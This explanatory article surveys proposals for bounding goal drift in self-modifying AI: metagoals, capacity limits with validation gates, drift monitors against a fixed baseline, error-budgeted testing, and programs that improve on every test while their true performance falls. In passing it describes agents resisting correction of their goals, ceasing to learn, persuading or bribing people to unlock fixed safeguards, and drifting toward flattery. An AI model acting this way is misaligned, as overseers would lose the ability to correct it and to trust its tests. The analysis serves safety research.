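When agents working on that problem could rewrite their own values, the spread in scores between groups shrank about threefold. Scores fell for the agents that started out open and rose for those that started out cautious. In a preliminary analysis, most rewritten value statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. This resembles an objective shifting towards what the system already does, though the task itself may have pulled all the groups in the same direction. The result isn't a clean test of Omohundro's argument, because the agents were also trying to improve a score, so their value statements were never their whole objective.

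Goal preservation, where it works, protects a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified objective will resist its designers' attempts to correct that objective. If the designers intended the objective to improve as the agent learned about human values, the agent would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers the reward it expects.

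*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses this conflict by distinguishing changes by their source. Its scoring of actions removes only instrumental reasons to preserve a goal, so it starts from "basic" goals, which place no value on which goal the system has. The system should then accept updates only through designated channels, so that developers can correct it but a stranger's message can't. Those channels must be secure, because the system would have no reason of its own to resist a harmful update that came through one.

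## Proposals for bounding goal change in self-modifying systems

A system that can rewrite itself can also rewrite the rules that limit its changes, so bounding how far its goals move requires keeping something fixed. Researchers have proposed fixing a rule about how goals may change, a measure of distance, a limit on what the system can learn, or a test that someone runs from outside the system.

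### Goals about goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that developers can keep any part of an advanced system unchangeable. Such a system could adapt its other parts to get around the fixed one, or persuade or bribe someone to unlock it. He instead proposes giving the system a metagoal, so that it would spend most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some of it on making each change to those goals smaller than the last.

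Write G(t) for the goals at time t, N for the time between comparisons, and d for a measure of how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal is then

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)),

where c is a constant below 1. If c is 0.5 and the first change has size 1, the next is below 0.5, the one after that is below 0.25, and the total never reaches 2, however often the system rewrites itself.

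To argue that the system also reaches a stable state, Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem. The theorem concerns a map F that takes each state to the next one, in a space with no missing limit points. Suppose that for some c below 1 and every pair of states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y).

Then F leaves exactly one state unchanged, and applying F repeatedly converges to that state from any starting point. An example with c = 0.5 is F(x) = x/2 + 1, which leaves 2 unchanged.

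| Step | Start at 10 | Start at 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 0.625 |

In Goertzel's version, a state is a probability distribution over everything about the system, including its goals and memory, and F carries this distribution from one long interval to the next. He calls his treatment semi-formal. He argues, but doesn't prove, that F contracts on average because goals largely determine the rest of the system's behaviour. He also lists seven ways the argument could fail. For instance, the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or changes outside the metagoal's scope might gradually weaken it.

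The argument has another gap that he doesn't list. The metagoal limits successive changes within one system, whereas the theorem requires two systems with different starting goals to move closer together. Suppose two systems have single numbers as goals, starting at 0 and 10, and each number rises by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. Both systems satisfy the metagoal for any c above 0.5. Their goals approach 2 and 12, still 10 apart, so F is not a contraction.

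Developers probably shouldn't want goal change to be a true contraction. Under one, a system that began with good goals and one that began with bad goals would end up with the same goals, which would be stable but wouldn't preserve anything the developers had put in.

Noise can also move the goals far from where they started, even when each change is small. Goertzel expects random influences to leave the goals with a small "tremor", like a damped oscillator that someone keeps nudging. But an oscillator has a spring that pulls it back to a fixed position, while the metagoal only damps changes, as friction does. Suppose each change in a goal is half the previous change plus a random push of typical size 0.01. The changes stay small, at about 0.012, but after 10,000 of them the goal has typically moved by 2. To prevent this objective drift, the metagoal would have to pull the goals towards a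 fixed reference, by comparing the current goals with the original ones instead of the most recent ones.

### When the rule and the measure can change too

In the simplest of Goertzel's three levels, only the ordinary goals may change. The metagoal and the measure of distance stay fixed, which is in tension with his doubts about unchangeable parts.

At the next level, the system may also rewrite the metagoal, provided that successive changes to it shrink too. Goertzel thinks this strengthens the argument, but now only the metagoal itself limits changes to the metagoal. He treats c as a fixed number, yet a system that can rewrite its metagoal can rewrite c. Suppose c rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and so on, halving its distance from 1 each time. The metagoal allows this because each change to c is half the one before. If the goals always change by almost as much as the current c permits,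 the changes to them shrink at first but level off at about 0.29 of their original size and continue forever.

At the last level, the measure of distance can also change, and each version is used to evaluate the next. To analyse this, Goertzel introduces a fixed "super-metric" that the system never uses. He assumes that if a change shrinks in the system's measure, it also shrinks in the fixed one. This is guaranteed only if the two measures nearly agree, and nothing in the proposal ensures that they do. Suppose the system's measure always gives between a and b times the fixed distance. A change that shrinks by a factor of c in the system's measure is then guaranteed to shrink only by a factor of cb/a in the fixed one. If c = 0.5 and b is at least 2a, the change need not shrink at all in the fixed measure.

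Goertzel also considers systems whose goals should keep changing, but slowly. One version limits the change in each interval to some amount k, which bounds how fast goals drift but not how far. With k = 0.01, goals can move by 1 in 100 intervals. For this version he uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a suitable set to itself leaves some state unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that the system ever approaches that state. For example, repeatedly rotating a disc by a quarter turn leaves its centre fixed, but no other point gets any closer to the centre.

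### A limit on capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, restrict the models a system may adopt but not its goals. They study a learner that classifies examples and can also change the kind of model it uses. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of models can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree 3 in one variable can change sign up to three times, so they can split four points into two groups in every possible way, and their capacity is 4. Polynomials of degree 99 can fit any labelling of 100 examples, even a random one, so a perfect fit to 100 examples is no evidence that the model is right.

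The central result concerns the set of all models that the system could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. If this set has finite capacity, then with enough examples the learned model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best model in the set, and the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. If the capacity is infinite, no such guarantee exists. The proof applies a classical theorem of statistics to the reachable set.

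Limiting the capacity of each stage separately isn't enough. A stage that contains a single model has capacity zero, but an endless series of such stages can together include a model for every possible labelling. Each step can also look sensible at the time. For example, raising a polynomial's degree by one never worsens its best fit to the existing data, so a system that judges changes by fit could keep raising the degree indefinitely.

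Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule, which accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

- On a separate validation set, the new model's error is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.
- All the new models belong to a family whose capacity is at most K, and someone chose that family before looking at the validation data.

A self-modifying system can be restricted to changes that lower its measured error by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the family it chooses from, and τ is the real improvement required. The measurements of the old and new models could each be wrong by ε, in opposite directions, so this threshold ensures that the true error falls by at least τ. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. The rule also limits the number of changes, because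 each one must lower the true error by at least 0.01. A system that starts with a true error of 0.30, in a family whose best model has a true error of 0.10, can make at most 20.

Because ε covers the whole family at once, the system can reuse the same validation data for every change. A larger K increases ε, and halving ε takes about four times as much data.

The theorems assume all the data come from one fixed distribution, and this assumption fails for a system that changes its own surroundings. Wang and colleagues also point out that modern networks often learn well at capacities where worst-case guarantees are very weak, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean learning fails. For safety, the larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only accuracy, so a system could pass both gates while becoming very accurate at predicting which lies people will believe.

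It is also unclear what the limit should cover. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) suggest that a coding agent may be able to reach new solutions while its weights stay frozen, by rewriting the tools and tests around the model. For example, it might write a script that isolates tests, then use the script to check patches it couldn't check before. A limit that counted only the weights would miss this. They propose an experiment that adds tools one at a time to a fixed model, but haven't run it.

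### Staying correctable

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same three Columbia researchers, builds a broader argument on the capacity result. They argue that behavioural tests certify what a system does now, while long-run safety depends on whether people can still teach it later. They call a system teachable if, after any series of permitted self-modifications, it can still absorb corrections and apply them generally. Teachability differs from corrigibility because a system can be willing to accept correction and still have lost the ability to learn from it.

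One proposal is to test the system by giving it a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes on related cases. A system that fixes only the listed examples would fail. The same proposal includes reserving some capacity for correction, such as a group of parameters that ordinary training can't change.

A small supporting experiment compared two simple classifiers, one trained up to a fixed limit on the sum of its step sizes and the other to more than twice that limit. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. An identical round of corrections then raised accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the limited classifier and by 0.44 in the other. This 0.06-point difference is weak evidence, because the reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33 points. The experiment also did not involve self-modification, since the researchers simply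 trained one classifier for longer than the other.

A teachable system can also learn to behave worse. Chat models that start answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths problems are, if anything, too easy to teach. Preserving the ability to learn from correction therefore helps only if someone controls who does the correcting.

### Measuring drift from the first answer

SAHOO is a monitoring system that compares a model's current behaviour with a fixed starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model received feedback on its last answer and wrote a new one. Its weights never changed, so the model was only revising its answers, which is a mild form of self-improvement.

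A "Goal Drift Index" combines four differences between the new answer and the baseline: meaning (weighted 0.38), the distribution of recent answers (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). Sahoo and colleagues fitted these weights to human judgements of drift on a small set of tasks. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, the answer breaks all its constraints, the risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or quality stops changing.

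| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, and 91 of its 170 violations were fabrications. The average index stayed below the limit for all three kinds of task, but the standard deviation was about 0.12, so some individual tasks probably exceeded the limit. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the model without the safeguards, so we don't know how much drift the safeguards prevented. They also give two different figures for the share of tasks that settled, 91.5% and 27.5%.

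The fixed starting point is the best feature of the design, because it makes slow drift detectable even when each change is small. However, the index measures how much an answer differs from the original, and the difference may be an improvement. Correcting a wrong answer raises the index, while inserting the word "not" into a safety instruction may hardly affect it. Sahoo and colleagues warn that if the original behaviour is bad, the index measures distance from bad behaviour.

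Their bound on drift assumes that when a cycle changes quality by ΔQ, it changes drift by at most L|ΔQ| for some constant L. Adding up the cycles gives

expected drift after C cycles ≤ initial drift + L · (expected sum of |ΔQ|).

The right-hand side grows in proportion to C as long as quality keeps fluctuating, because absolute changes can't cancel. Sahoo and colleagues say it grows only like √C when the average gain is zero, but this looks like a mistake. If the changes are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, 100 cycles add about 80σ, not the roughly 10σ that √C growth would imply. With L = 1 and σ = 0.05, the bound passes 0.44 within 12 cycles. Real drift may be smaller, since this is only an upper limit.

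The assumption is doubtful because two programs can pass the same tests and look quite different, so drift can change while quality doesn't. In a further result, drift levels off at Lμ/(1 − L), where μ is the average gain and L is below 1. This result assumes that only a share L of the existing drift carries over to the next cycle, which doesn't follow from the earlier assumption.

### Passing every test while getting worse

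A system that tests each change before adopting it will sometimes make mistakes, and these add up over many changes. If a test wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time, and the system tries 40 useless changes, it has about an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) set one error budget for the whole run of tests. If the total allowed risk is δ, test number k gets a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). For δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. They prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. Stricter tests need more data, but by their formula the fortieth needs only about twice as much as an ordinary 5% test to have a 90% chance of accepting the same real improvement.

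In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) uses a fixed error budget in a coding agent that may change only a small adapter and the software around its frozen base model. On 52 programming tasks, the design's checking and search methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

The proof by Wu and colleagues requires a fixed objective and a test that the system cannot alter. Even then, the measured objective may not be the one people care about. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of programs that improve on every test while getting steadily worse. Their example involves no sampling error and no attempt to cheat.

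The test gives each program a set of tasks with a time limit and counts the correct answers that arrive in time. The true score counts all correct answers, however late. With four tasks, the series has three versions.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right, too late | Right, too late | Right, too late | Right, too late | 0 | 4 |
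| 1 | Right, in time | Right, too late | Right, too late | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Right, in time | Right, in time | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each new version speeds up one answer and ruins another that the test wasn't counting. With 2k tasks, k changes raise the tested score from 0 to k while lowering the true score from 2k to k. The test works as designed at every step, since it accepts only changes that raise the score it measures. An error budget wouldn't help, because random errors aren't causing the decline.

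Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. A limit long enough for the slow answers gives the three versions scores of 4, 3 and 2, so the decline becomes visible. By then the system has already adopted the worse versions, and developers can go back to version 0 only if they have kept it. The same construction works against any longer fixed limit if the slow answers arrive after that limit. How fast the true score could fall when a system adapts to the testing schedule remains an open question.

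They also prove that no automatic test can be perfect. Suppose a test always decides whether a new program is better than an old one that fails its task. Someone can write a program that runs this test on itself, then fails if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help if the test must be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. A test can still be safe if it rejects every change that comes without a proof of improvement, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem doesn't apply if the decision includes a human judgement, but the human may still judge wrongly.

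A good first change is poor evidence that later changes will help. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two systems whose first changes are identical and have identical effects, so no measurement of the first step could tell the systems apart. Yet one can improve further, while no later change to the other affects its reward.

### What each proposal holds fixed

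| Proposal | What must stay fixed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, goals may change | The metagoal and the measure of distance | Noise moves the goals without limit |
| Goertzel, everything may change | Nothing inside the system | The rule weakens by steps that it allows |
| Wang and colleagues | The capacity limit, the gates and the source of the data | The system learns a harmful goal accurately |
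| Sahoo and colleagues | The baseline answers and the drift index | The index misses small but harmful changes |
| Wu and colleagues | The objective and the test | The objective leaves out something people want |
| Moser and colleagues | An occasional test with a longer limit | Failures lie beyond the longer limit |

In the previous section's example, a chatbot's flattery and its objective rise together at a steady 0.08 per unit of time. Goertzel's metagoal would rule this out because the changes aren't shrinking, but his version for slowly changing goals would allow it indefinitely if the speed limit were 0.08 or more. The capacity limit wouldn't stop it, since a chatbot needs no extra capacity to flatter more. The validation gate would block the drift if developers kept using the original user ratings, but might let it through if they collected new ones. Comparing the chatbot's later answers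 with its first ones would show a growing difference, as long as the index registers flattery.

A fixed standard therefore catches this kind of drift better than one that changes with the system or its users, but it can't improve. If the original ratings already rewarded some flattery, the gate would block every attempt to reduce it.

Someone also has to keep the standard fixed. Wang and colleagues say that their gates work only if the system can't change them, or if every change to them has to preserve the capacity limit. They acknowledge that this leads to a regress, because whatever guards the gates needs guarding too, and they don't claim to have solved it. Goertzel warns that a capable system could persuade or bribe someone to unlock a fixed part, a risk that applies to gates, baselines and outside tests. His alternative relies on the system wanting its goals to stay stable, rather than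 on locks, so it works only as long as the system still wants that.
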